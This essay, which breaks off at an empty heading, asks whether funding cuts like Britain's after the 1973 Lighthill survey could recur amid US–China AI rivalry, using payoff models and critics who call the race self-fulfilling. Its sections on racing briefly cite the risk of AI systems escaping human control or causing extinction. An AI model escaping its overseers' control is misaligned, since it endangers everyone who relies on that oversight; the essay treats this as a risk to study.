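# US–China rivalry, many funders and open models as obstacles to another AI winter

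## Britain's retreat after 1973 and what would count as a repeat

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research and interest in it fall sharply. Britain's began in 1973, when the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, published a sceptical survey of the field by the mathematician Sir James Lighthill. Much of the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost ten years.

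Many people think a retreat like Britain's could not happen now, because the United States and China are competing for the lead in AI, many firms and states fund it, and developers have released trained models that anyone can copy. These arguments often rest on the inevitability claim, which holds that somebody will build advanced AI whatever any one country, company or public decides. "Advanced AI" here usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people do, though definitions vary. Some opponents reply that belief in a race helps to produce it, and others that money can leave a field without anyone agreeing to stop. Both camps cite Britain, so it matters what Britain gave up and how.

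### Why the council wanted a survey

British AI was small and concentrated. The main groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex, according to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, a web archive's copy of the survey with a short history attached. Edinburgh was better known. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) lists it with Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the handful of places in the world that did AI research in the 1960s. Edinburgh's department began in 1966 with a large grant from the council, held by the wartime Bletchley Park codebreaker Donald Michie, the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory.

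By the early 1970s the council had two worries about the AI research it funded. The first was cost. Grant applications were rising, and Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC-10, the expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. In today's terms, this was a dispute over compute, the chips and running time that AI work uses. The second worry was conflict among the researchers. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted computer models of the human mind, and they fell out. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970. Jim Howe, who took over Gregory's research group, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the council heard about the discord and reacted by inviting Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill's own introduction mentions only the growing number of applications.

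The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, invited Lighthill to write the survey. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluids. He had no background in AI and presented the survey as a lay person's view of the field after two months of reading, letters and conversations. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) cites a bill in Lighthill's papers for £491.40, covering thirty-nine days' work. Lighthill dated the survey July 1972, and the council published it the next year with replies from other scientists.

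Agar concludes that the council gave "a preliminary steer to the direction of this apparently independent report". He also shows that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Because Lighthill already leaned the same way as Flowers, it is hard to say how much Flowers influenced the report.

Michie (1990) also points out, in *Lighthill 17 years on*, that the council's own computing committee had reviewed the subject in 1972 and marked out machine intelligence for increased support. He says Flowers read that review in draft and then commissioned Lighthill on a personal basis, and that the full council never formally considered the result. Michie lost his main project, so he is not a neutral witness. But he cites Flowers's preface on the commissioning, and Lighthill also attributes the decision to the chairman.

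### The three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, translating or proving theorems. Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system, built to help biologists and psychologists. Category B sat between them, and its letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". By "robot" he meant a machine that mimicked some human ability, such as coordinating hand and eye, understanding a scene, using language or solving common-sense problems, without doing a useful job. Category B joined the other two into one field, so if the case for it failed, A belonged with engineering and C with the life sciences.

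Lighthill found respectable achievements in A and C, though fewer than researchers had promised. He admired DENDRAL, a program that worked out chemical structures from mass-spectrometer readings. He criticised the rest of category A, judging that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted" and that machine translation was the most notorious disappointment. He thought category C had helped psychologists tell workable theories from hopeless ones.

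Lighthill was most critical of Category B. Getting a robot to coordinate hand and eye as well as an octopus can learn to do had proved very hard, and problem-solving programs worked only where their programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about the problem. As a mathematician, he identified one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible combinations a program must consider grows far faster than the body of knowledge it works on. A program that chooses among ten options at each of twenty steps already faces a hundred billion billion sequences, and a faster computer helps very little. The forecasts also put him off. Respected scientists had written to tell him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale, and he thought it wise to compare such promises with earlier ones.

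John McCarthy (1974), who led AI research at Stanford, reviewed the survey and rejected its classification, which he said left out the field's main scientific activity: studying information and problem solving independently of any application and of how animals or people do it. He argued, for example, that playing chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If McCarthy was right, Lighthill had judged basic research by its contribution to neighbouring fields, a test on which it seldom does well. Lighthill's response to Terry Winograd's program, which conversed in near-ordinary English about blocks on a table, supports this objection. He greatly admired the program, which was just the kind of work category B described, but he cautioned against generalising from one success and expected the best follow-up to come through category C.

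McCarthy thought AI had been "only moderately successful", and he complained of researchers who got a computer to do something new and then published without explaining how it worked. He said the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of its work consisted of ways to control it. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (McCarthy, 1990), he recalled a debate at the Royal Institution in London, which the BBC filmed. He had pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, whose own subject was fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence.

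British scientists were divided. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham broadly agreed with Lighthill. So did Longuet-Higgins, a founder of the Edinburgh department, who criticised its robots and valued AI for what it revealed about human thought.

### What ended and what carried on

In his abstract, Agar describes a "dramatic slowing down" of AI research in Britain, for which others have held Lighthill's survey to be a major cause. This is more careful than the common summary that Britain ended support for AI at most of its universities. The country had only two main AI groups, so there were few universities where support could end.

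The clearest casualty was Freddy, Edinburgh's robot, which could pick parts out of a heap by sight and assemble them into a toy. Michie dates the decision to February 1973 and says that funding collapsed and most of the scientists who lost their posts found new ones overseas. Williams and colleagues date the robot's second version to 1973–1976, so some of the work seems to have continued after the decision. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. None of these accounts gives the sums, so the size of the cut is easier to judge from the loss of staff.

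In 1974 an Edinburgh University committee recommended keeping AI research but reorganising it. A single Department of Artificial Intelligence replaced the old school, Michie moved to a separate unit, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. By 1979 the department had four academic staff.

Those four and their colleagues got a good deal done. Howe lists automated reasoning, models of cognition, children's learning and the theory of computation as the decade's main lines of research. David Warren built a widely used version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Alan Bundy's group wrote a program that solved school mechanics problems posed in English. Geoffrey Hinton, later one of the best-known researchers in neural networks, finished his Edinburgh doctorate on computer vision under Longuet-Higgins in 1977. Some work that Lighthill would have put in his category B also survived, including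 a language for instructing assembly robots.

In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his survey had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. The quality of the surviving work gives this claim some support, but the department was left with a staff of four. Michie judged that the survey harmed British AI on its own terms, since Lighthill had meant to make the sound parts healthier and the most employable people were the most likely to emigrate. The department grew again only when government money returned in the 1980s.

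Britain's retreat after 1973 counts as an AI winter because funding fell sharply and many researchers left, even though a small core remained. A repeat would therefore not require the field to vanish.

### Why one funder's doubts were enough

The Science Research Council had paid to set up the Edinburgh department and was still its main sponsor. When it lost faith, a robotics group had no other funder of similar size to apply to. Gregory and Longuet-Higgins did have other support. The Medical Research Council paid for Gregory's new laboratory in Bristol, and a Royal Society professorship supported Longuet-Higgins from 1968 until he retired in 1988. Both could continue their work regardless of the Science Research Council's view of robotics, though the comparison is imperfect because Gregory had left before the survey and Longuet-Higgins agreed with much of it.

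Lighthill's survey could influence the council without being adopted. Martin Lam, a former civil servant, writes in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990) that he sat on a government research board in the same period as he served on a jury, and noticed that the two behaved alike. Members had no firm opinion until somebody voiced a strong one, and then they settled around it. He thinks the survey worked in the same way, especially on the great majority who had not read it, because knowing it was unfavourable to AI was enough to sway committee members who were at a loss. With two main groups in the field, one of them divided by infighting, a change of mood in one institution affected most AI research in Britain.

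No other government took part in Britain's retreat. In May 1973 eleven researchers from American institutions, including Stanford and MIT, wrote to Flowers, and another American letter followed in June. McCarthy later judged that the survey did little harm "except to the British competitive position". In those years a separate American law, the Mansfield Amendment, restricted the Defense Department to research with direct military relevance, which pushed American AI laboratories towards short projects.

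Opinion in each country did influence the other, though. Lighthill relied on a 1966 American review in judging machine translation. The United States had stopped funding that work after the review. Howe thinks Lighthill's survey reduced academic confidence in AI in the United States, but less than in Britain.

No one now has the influence over AI funding that Flowers had in Britain. Companies build most frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and pay for them with their own earnings and money from investors, lenders and customers. Governments in several countries, which do not take advice from one another, also fund research, military uses and computing facilities. If a sceptical professor persuaded one agency to stop funding AI, the field would lose little beyond that agency's money. But the funders might not decide independently, because they may depend on the same expectations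 or on one another.

### Three ways for the money or the work to stop

People who ask whether 1973 could happen again often mean different things. In a *national retreat*, such as Britain's, one country's funders withdraw while those elsewhere continue. In a *funding winter*, many funders withdraw at about the same time without having agreed to. In an *agreed halt*, states or companies decide together to stop or slow some AI development.

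A withdrawal by one government, a funding winter and an agreed halt have different causes, so an obstacle to one may not prevent the others. A government that fears a rival has a strong reason not to withdraw alone. That fear does much less to prevent a funding winter, in which no one chooses to let the rival win and each funder leaves because it no longer expects a return. If the rival's funders are leaving too, the fear also weakens. Having many funders protects against a single sceptical council and makes a halt harder to agree, since more parties must consent. It helps against a funding winter only to the extent that the funders judge independently. Published models would preserve what developers had already trained, but they would not pay for training the next one.

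An agreed halt also need not be an AI winter. Governments could stop a dangerous line of work while money and interest stayed high, and might do so for that reason. Secure investment in AI therefore would not rule out an agreement, and a failed attempt at one would not show that investment is safe.

Britain's retreat supports the inevitability claim as it applies to a single country. Britain withdrew, and AI research continued in California and Massachusetts, partly in the hands of people who had left Britain. But the claim is only about what any *one* country, company or public decides. The conclusion that nothing can stop AI also requires that the others neither lose interest at the same time nor agree to stop. Britain in 1973 cannot settle that, because nobody tried to get other countries to withdraw too. Michie insists that Britain did a substantial share of the world's best AI work,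 but the United States had more of the main centres, and Britain's withdrawal hardly affected the leading research. The British case therefore doesn't show what would happen if the United States or China withdrew today.

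## The case that rivalry makes a retreat impossible

Many American investors, officials and AI developers think the United States could not do today what Britain did in 1973, because China would take the lead and Americans would have to live with the result. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade.

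### Who holds the view

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared defences. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but its military technology was twenty to thirty years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in a hundred hours and lost 292 people, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. If AI systems took over AI research and sped it up, a lead of a few months might be enough. Writers on AI strategy call a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage.

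Aschenbrenner rated the best Chinese models of the time no higher than those of second-tier American developers, but he thought China could catch up if its government pursued AGI in earnest. Chinese factories could already make usable AI chips. In a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and its spies could easily steal research from poorly guarded American laboratories. He called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because two governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear its dangers would also fear falling behind, and each would expect the other to cheat.

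The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, said the United States had no choice and "must win", according to Semafor's *The US must win the AI race* (2025). *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, also calls on the "Free World" to win the race to AGI, though its author expects dangers that would remain whoever wins.

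Leaders of AI companies have made similar arguments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, according to Transformer's critical history *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In a 2024 essay he favoured allied countries developing AI quickly together and keeping the best chips from their rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), two philosophers who oppose racing, note in *Against racing to AGI* that Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, both link a more democratic world to democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. Anyone who believes this can keep building a technology they think is dangerous, on the grounds that somebody worse would lead if they stopped.

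Donald Trump's administration describes AI as a race, and its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title. In September 2026 Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, includes that remark in its coverage of a speech Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave that November. Bessent told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences but promised in the same speech to exchange methods for testing advanced models, so he evidently doesn't think rivalry rules out all cooperation. The administration also calls AI in general "superintelligence", so an official who promises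 to lead in superintelligence may not mean anything like Aschenbrenner's billions of automated scientists.

There is good evidence that fear of China influences American policy. The Defense Department's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and from October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". According to Mollman (2023), *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, Andreessen has noticed the same effect when he mentions China.

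Many people who give this warning benefit from it. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians that a state bill on AI safety testing would let China take the lead. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The warning may still be true, but because of their interest, the number of people repeating it is weak evidence, and the argument has to be judged on its reasoning.

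These statements are also nearly all advice. If the United States could not retreat, nobody would need to urge it to stay in. Aschenbrenner hopes for a lead of about two years so that the leader could use part of it for safety, for example by waiting six months at a critical point. A lead of two months would not allow that. On his account, rivalry prevents delay only when the race is close. To conclude that the United States will not withdraw because it must not fall behind, one must also assume that governments see the danger and act on it.

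### Three arguments that people run together

Unlike the arguments from many funders and open models, the rivalry argument depends on what governments will do out of fear of a rival's lead.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave a reason to think that a discovery is hard to prevent when many people can pursue it, in a February 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before they could do much with them, because computing cost too much. Once computing is cheap enough, any doctoral student can experiment, and somebody will find what works. Dafoe infers that a breakthrough can't come much before the computing it needs is affordable and is unlikely to come much after. The inference is strongest for ideas that one person can test on a modest budget, and weaker for systems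 that cost billions of dollars to train, because few organisations can pay for them.

The argument from public models relies on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, makes it in *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a summary published by their firm, a16z. He says that while the Biden administration favoured closed models, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released open ones, which now run "inside every major US company and university lab". That is hard to believe as stated, but his argument requires only that the models are widely used. He also calls it a delusion to think that American laboratories could have kept their secrets, since they employ so many Chinese nationals. Whatever one makes of that reason, a government that ended its own AI programme could not remove published models from other people's computers.

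The three arguments are hard to reconcile. If secrets leak and rivals can download good models, a country that falls behind can catch up without spending much, so it has less reason to fear domination by the leader. But if the leader can keep its best models to itself, its rivals have more to fear, and public models preserve only what the leader chose not to protect. Aschenbrenner avoids this problem by demanding that American laboratories lock down their research, but Horowitz thinks they can't. Anyone who accepts both men's conclusions has to explain how China could gain a decisive lead from a technology that nobody can keep secret.

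### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma

A simple game can represent the fear of a rival. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race towards AGI or hold back, and neither can see the other's choice in time to respond. If both hold back, each gets a result worth 4. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend heavily and take more risks. If only one races, it gains the lead and gets 5, while the other gets 0. Each cell of the table lists the American result first.

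| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2, though each would get 4 if both held back.

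In this model, the United States does better by racing whatever China intends. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, to the United States, and holding back is worth 4*p*. The difference is 2 − *p*, which is positive for every probability from 0 to 1. Even if the United States were certain that China would hold back, racing would be worth 1 more. Proponents of this model can therefore grant that China is peaceful, or that it shows little interest in AGI today, and still conclude that the United States should race.

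People often escape prisoner's dilemmas because they meet again and can punish whoever cheated last time. A decisive strategic advantage would prevent this, because the loser could not punish the winner. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks arms control is so unstable around the arrival of superintelligence. In his view, if one country raced ahead and succeeded, the other could never recover, so no government could risk waiting to see whether the other kept its word.

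This argument depends on the order of the four payoffs. If inspectors could catch a country racing alone and allies would penalise it, its payoff might fall from 5 to 3. Holding back would then be the better reply to a rival who held back, and each side's choice would depend on what it expected the other to do. A government that thought an uncontrolled race was likely to kill everyone might also rate mutual racing below 0, the payoff for losing, and would then hold back even against a rival who raced.

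Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a matrix whose payoffs rank in the same order as those above, with 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing, 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. They then reduce mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste adds to the risks of losing control of AI, of its misuse and of war. Racing still yields 4 rather than 3 against a rival who holds back, and 1 rather than 0 against one who races. So the danger of a race, at the size they give it, makes racing worse for both sides but does not remove either side's incentive to race.

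Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Racing then only ties with holding back when the rival holds back, and they conclude that it is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still better when the rival races, so on these numbers a government that even slightly suspects its rival will race would do better to race too. To reach their conclusion, they need their further claim that a country's own restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back. They also mention in a note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, but set the point aside. At full weight, it could change the result by itself.

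### Dafoe's theory of competition

A prisoner's dilemma describes two governments at one moment. Dafoe has a more general theory, military–economic adaptationism, of why societies adopt powerful technologies whether or not their members want them. He began to develop it in his doctoral thesis in the early 2010s.

Dafoe was responding to a dispute among scholars. Some writers of the 1960s to 1980s had described technology as a force with its own direction that carried people along. Later historians and sociologists, the social constructivists, looked closely at how inventors and users made decisions, and found competing ideas and many dead ends but no autonomous force. They regarded "technological determinism" as a mistake that no serious scholar would defend. Dafoe thinks both groups saw something real at different scales. He compares them to scientists who study waves. Some explain ripples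 by the wind and others by thrown stones, and both laugh at a colleague who has noticed that the water rises with the moon, although he is right about the tides even before he can explain the mechanism.

Dafoe's mechanism is selection by economic and military competition. A small group can build more or less what it likes, but if it wants its way of living to last or spread, it needs resources and so competes economically with other groups. For most of history, groups also eventually faced attack by a neighbour. When one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Critics of determinism used to say that technology only opens a door. Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

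Competition can affect decisions without being visible. Wars are rare, and a historian studying one workshop or ministry would seldom see one. But people anticipate competition, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid a crash. A government may adopt a weapon because its planners imagine what would happen without it. Dafoe admits that this makes his theory hard to test, since an ideology of military greatness could also explain the decision.

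Dafoe gives Japan as a clear example. In his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had largely forgotten how. This lasted about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted him to stop firing. He said he would return in a year with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government took power and set out to learn Western industry as fast as it could. Dafoe concludes that Japan did choose to stop making guns, but could keep to that choice only while stronger countries left it alone.

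Dafoe's argument implies several conditions. The technology has to give its users an advantage in wealth or war, or competition won't select for it. The countries that have it must also be able to reach those that don't. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Japan could hold out because it was an island, and that a country on the open steppe would have felt the threat much sooner. Competition must also be intense enough. Dafoe says military competition has declined a great deal in modern times and countries now share more of a common culture, either of which could weaken the pressure, though he thinks national security claims still have great force in domestic politics. The time scale matters too, since choice is easier to see in a single decision than across centuries.

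The theory supports the inevitability claim only over long periods. Tokugawa Japan gave up a militarily decisive technology for about two hundred years, while an AI winter need last only a few years. A country could abandon AI for twenty years and then hurry back under foreign pressure, which would fit Dafoe's account. Competition rules out even a short retreat only if a rival's lead in AI would become dangerous within months or years, as Aschenbrenner believes.

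Dafoe thinks individuals still have some power. Some critics of the AI industry say that calling AGI inevitable leaves citizens unable to imagine anything else. He replies that people who want to shape history need to know where the system will resist change, so that they can put their effort where it will have a lasting effect. He joined Google DeepMind partly because he thinks a great deal can depend on who is involved at a few critical moments.

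### What the fear of a rival assumes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the call to race. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that controlling AGI when competitors don't would give a decisive strategic advantage, and the third is that national security depends heavily on who gets that advantage. The fourth is that some other actor is already racing or is likely to.

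If AGI were fifty years off, a government could let a rival lead for a decade and lose little. Some of the people who talk most about racing don't think AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to the Trump White House, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which the United States would achieve by selling chips and software abroad. A country that dropped out of this ordinary commercial competition would lose markets and influence, but it would not face the sudden, permanent domination that Aschenbrenner warns of.

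The most contested assumption is that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined such an advantage in 2014 as enough of a lead to achieve "complete world domination". The usual reasoning is that AGI would automate most work, so its owner's economy and science would race ahead and bring military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would be enough. If AI improved through numbered levels, they argue, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it is much less clear that it could dominate one at level 29. The leader would have to get far ahead and stay there while its competitors stole its models, trained their own on its outputs, or sabotaged its data centres as soon as they felt threatened.

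History gives some support to these doubts. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how armed forces took up electricity, helps to show how slowly societies can adopt new technology, even though Dafoe thinks competition forces them to adopt it. Electricity changed communications, fortifications, transport and the control of weapons, and it made the factories behind the armies more productive. But according to the published version, these changes took many decades to spread, and the armed forces that gained most could draw on civilian industry and electrical skills. Ding and Dafoe think AI will plausibly transform armed forces just as broadly. If it does so at a similar pace, a country that started late would suffer for it but would have time to respond.

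Aschenbrenner would answer that AI, unlike electricity, could improve itself. Each level of capability might then arrive faster than the last, and a small lead would become a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but reply that such a rapid process would also be the hardest to control, and that no government would benefit from a lead in systems that no human controls. They describe their own doubts as inconclusive, which seems right, because both sides are guessing about systems that nobody has built.

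The remaining assumptions are about people. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could enforce his rule forever, using robot police who never disobey and lie detectors for every citizen. He also writes that he doesn't know the intentions of China's rulers. Readers can accept this assumption without expecting the worst of them, because any government would dislike being at another's mercy.

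In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote mostly about what China would do "if and when" its leaders woke up to AGI. A year later, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and companies, and many of the best models were open to all. The simple prisoner's dilemma doesn't require a rival who is already racing, since racing is the better choice even against one who holds back. But that result depends on a large prize for being the only one to race. Anyone who doubts that racing alone would bring a decisive advantage needs an active rival to justify the expense.

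American conduct has not closely matched the theory either. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of the essay's forecasts, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over the leading laboratories and treat AI as a matter of national survival. Instead, it struck commercial deals and loosened controls on chip exports. A government that believed a rival could gain permanent dominance within months would be unlikely to sell that rival better chips.

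### Whether continued work leads to AGI

If all four assumptions hold and both governments race, somebody will continue to work on AI. That doesn't mean anybody will reach AGI, because a government's motive for building something has no bearing on whether its engineers can. Only the first assumption addresses whether they can, and the evidence for it has to come from research on AI itself. Aschenbrenner argues for it separately, from the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms. Others are less sure about the method. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, thinks that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If he is right, the two countries could compete for years to build ever larger language models without reaching AGI.

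The claim that "somebody will continue" is also much weaker than it sounds, because a field can lose most of its money while work goes on in two countries. In Britain, Edinburgh's four academic staff went on writing programs throughout the 1970s. Rivalry would rule out a winter only if it kept spending near its present level.

Most of that spending comes from private investors rather than from the governments whose fear drives the argument. The Defense Department's AI request for 2024, after three years of warnings about China, was $1.8 billion. Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI over several years, according to Transformer. The prisoner's dilemma leaves out private investors because its only players are governments, each deciding for a whole country. If investors lost confidence, the rivalry would protect AI only if governments were prepared to replace their money. Neither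 the Pentagon's AI budget nor the export controls came near the scale required. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, did propose something of the kind in 2024, a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

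## The case that the race is a belief that makes itself true

The commission wanted its programme because it thought China was also pursuing AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that its report cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz, who repeats the point in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that an American Manhattan Project might well lead China to start one of its own, in which case the commission would have caused the race it claimed to be responding to.

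That would make the race a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false when people first hold it but leads them to act in ways that make it true. If the two countries race only because each expects the other to, their rivalry is a less reliable obstacle to a retreat than it seems, because it lasts only as long as those expectations.

### Merton's bank

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which opens with an imaginary bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is flourishing and could quickly turn much of what it owns into cash. One Wednesday, factory workers queue to withdraw their money because they have heard that the bank is insolvent. No bank can repay everyone at once, so each new person in the queue gives the remaining depositors a better reason to join it, and by the end of Thursday the bank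 is insolvent.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads to new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". To show that the AI race is one, a critic has to establish that the belief in a race was false at first, that it changed what governments or companies did, and that their conduct made it true. Merton warned that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof that he was right from the start. In an example closer to AI, he described two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stocks of weapons grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring one about.

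Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a later review by a sociologist, makes the test stricter by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. Sometimes there was no definite fact that could have made the first belief false. When police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it may be pointless to ask whether the crowd was already violent, but we can still ask whether it would have gone home if the police had held off. Biggs therefore counts beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". The AI case may be of this kind, because in 2017 neither government had settled how far it would go to reach AGI.

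He also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is the only reason, so driving on the left is a convention and not a self-fulfilling prophecy. A bank run meets the requirement because the depositors think they have discovered a fact about the bank.

Biggs's test can also show that a belief is an excuse. Merton argued that white Americans believed black Americans were less intelligent, denied them a decent education for that reason, and then cited the poor results as evidence. Biggs suspects that the belief mostly rationalised hatred and fear, in which case changing it would not have improved the schools. A company that mentions China whenever it asks for lighter regulation raises the same doubt, since it might have wanted it anyway.

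A self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to tell from an accurate prediction. When a bank fails after a rumour that it is insolvent, the rumour may have caused the failure, or the bank may already have been insolvent. Medical researchers can separate a drug's effect from the effect of patients' expectations by giving some patients a placebo, but nobody can rerun the years since 2017 with American officials believing something different about China.

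### What the critics deny

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, treated the rhetoric of a race and an actual race as separate risks. They feared that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration instead. But they saw some basis for the rhetoric, since industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI.

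Ó hÉigeartaigh's later chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), is about a more specific story, that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world permanently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his verdict that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's history of race rhetoric, whose author has worked with him on the subject, adds that the fiction could fulfil itself. The 2018 paper and the later chapter can both be right, since a country can want to lead in AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

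*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024), an essay for Palladium magazine, explains how belief in a race might create one. Chinese leaders can also hear the warnings that AI companies and their investors address to Washington. If they accept that whoever falls behind in AI will be subject to the winner forever, they have good reason to catch up by any means available, or to stop the country in the lead, for example by disrupting the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. American officials then point to China's efforts as a reason to move faster. Werner agrees with the companies that AI is too powerful to let a rival take the lead, but objects that their way of talking about it makes a rival more dangerous.

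In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay on the legal website Lawfare, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that competition in AI is not a race in the ordinary sense because it has no finish line. They also think leads in AI are short because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It said little about its methods, but the release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced machines for printing chips have lasted for decades. They say those leads rest on factories, capital and practical know-how, whereas ideas about AI spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. But training the largest models also takes a great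 deal of capital and hardware, which weakens the contrast.

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl also objects to treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. According to the article's subtitle, neither country can achieve true technological dominance.

Arbel and Tokson say that there is no race, and also that talk of a race may create one. They use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. The two claims are compatible because "there is a race" can mean either that whoever reaches advanced AI first will gain a lasting advantage, or that both governments are trying to get there first. Belief can't make the first claim true. If a lead in AI soon disappears, it will do so however hard the two countries compete, just as predicting the return of Halley's comet, in Merton's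 example, doesn't change its orbit. But governments act on their beliefs, so believing in a race can lead them to compete. The United States and China could therefore run a real and dangerous race for a lasting advantage that doesn't exist.

Kahl, Arbel and Tokson mainly dispute the prize, while Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes whether China is competing for it. Only his claim could become false because people ignored it, so it is the only one that fits Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

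### When a belief about the rival matters

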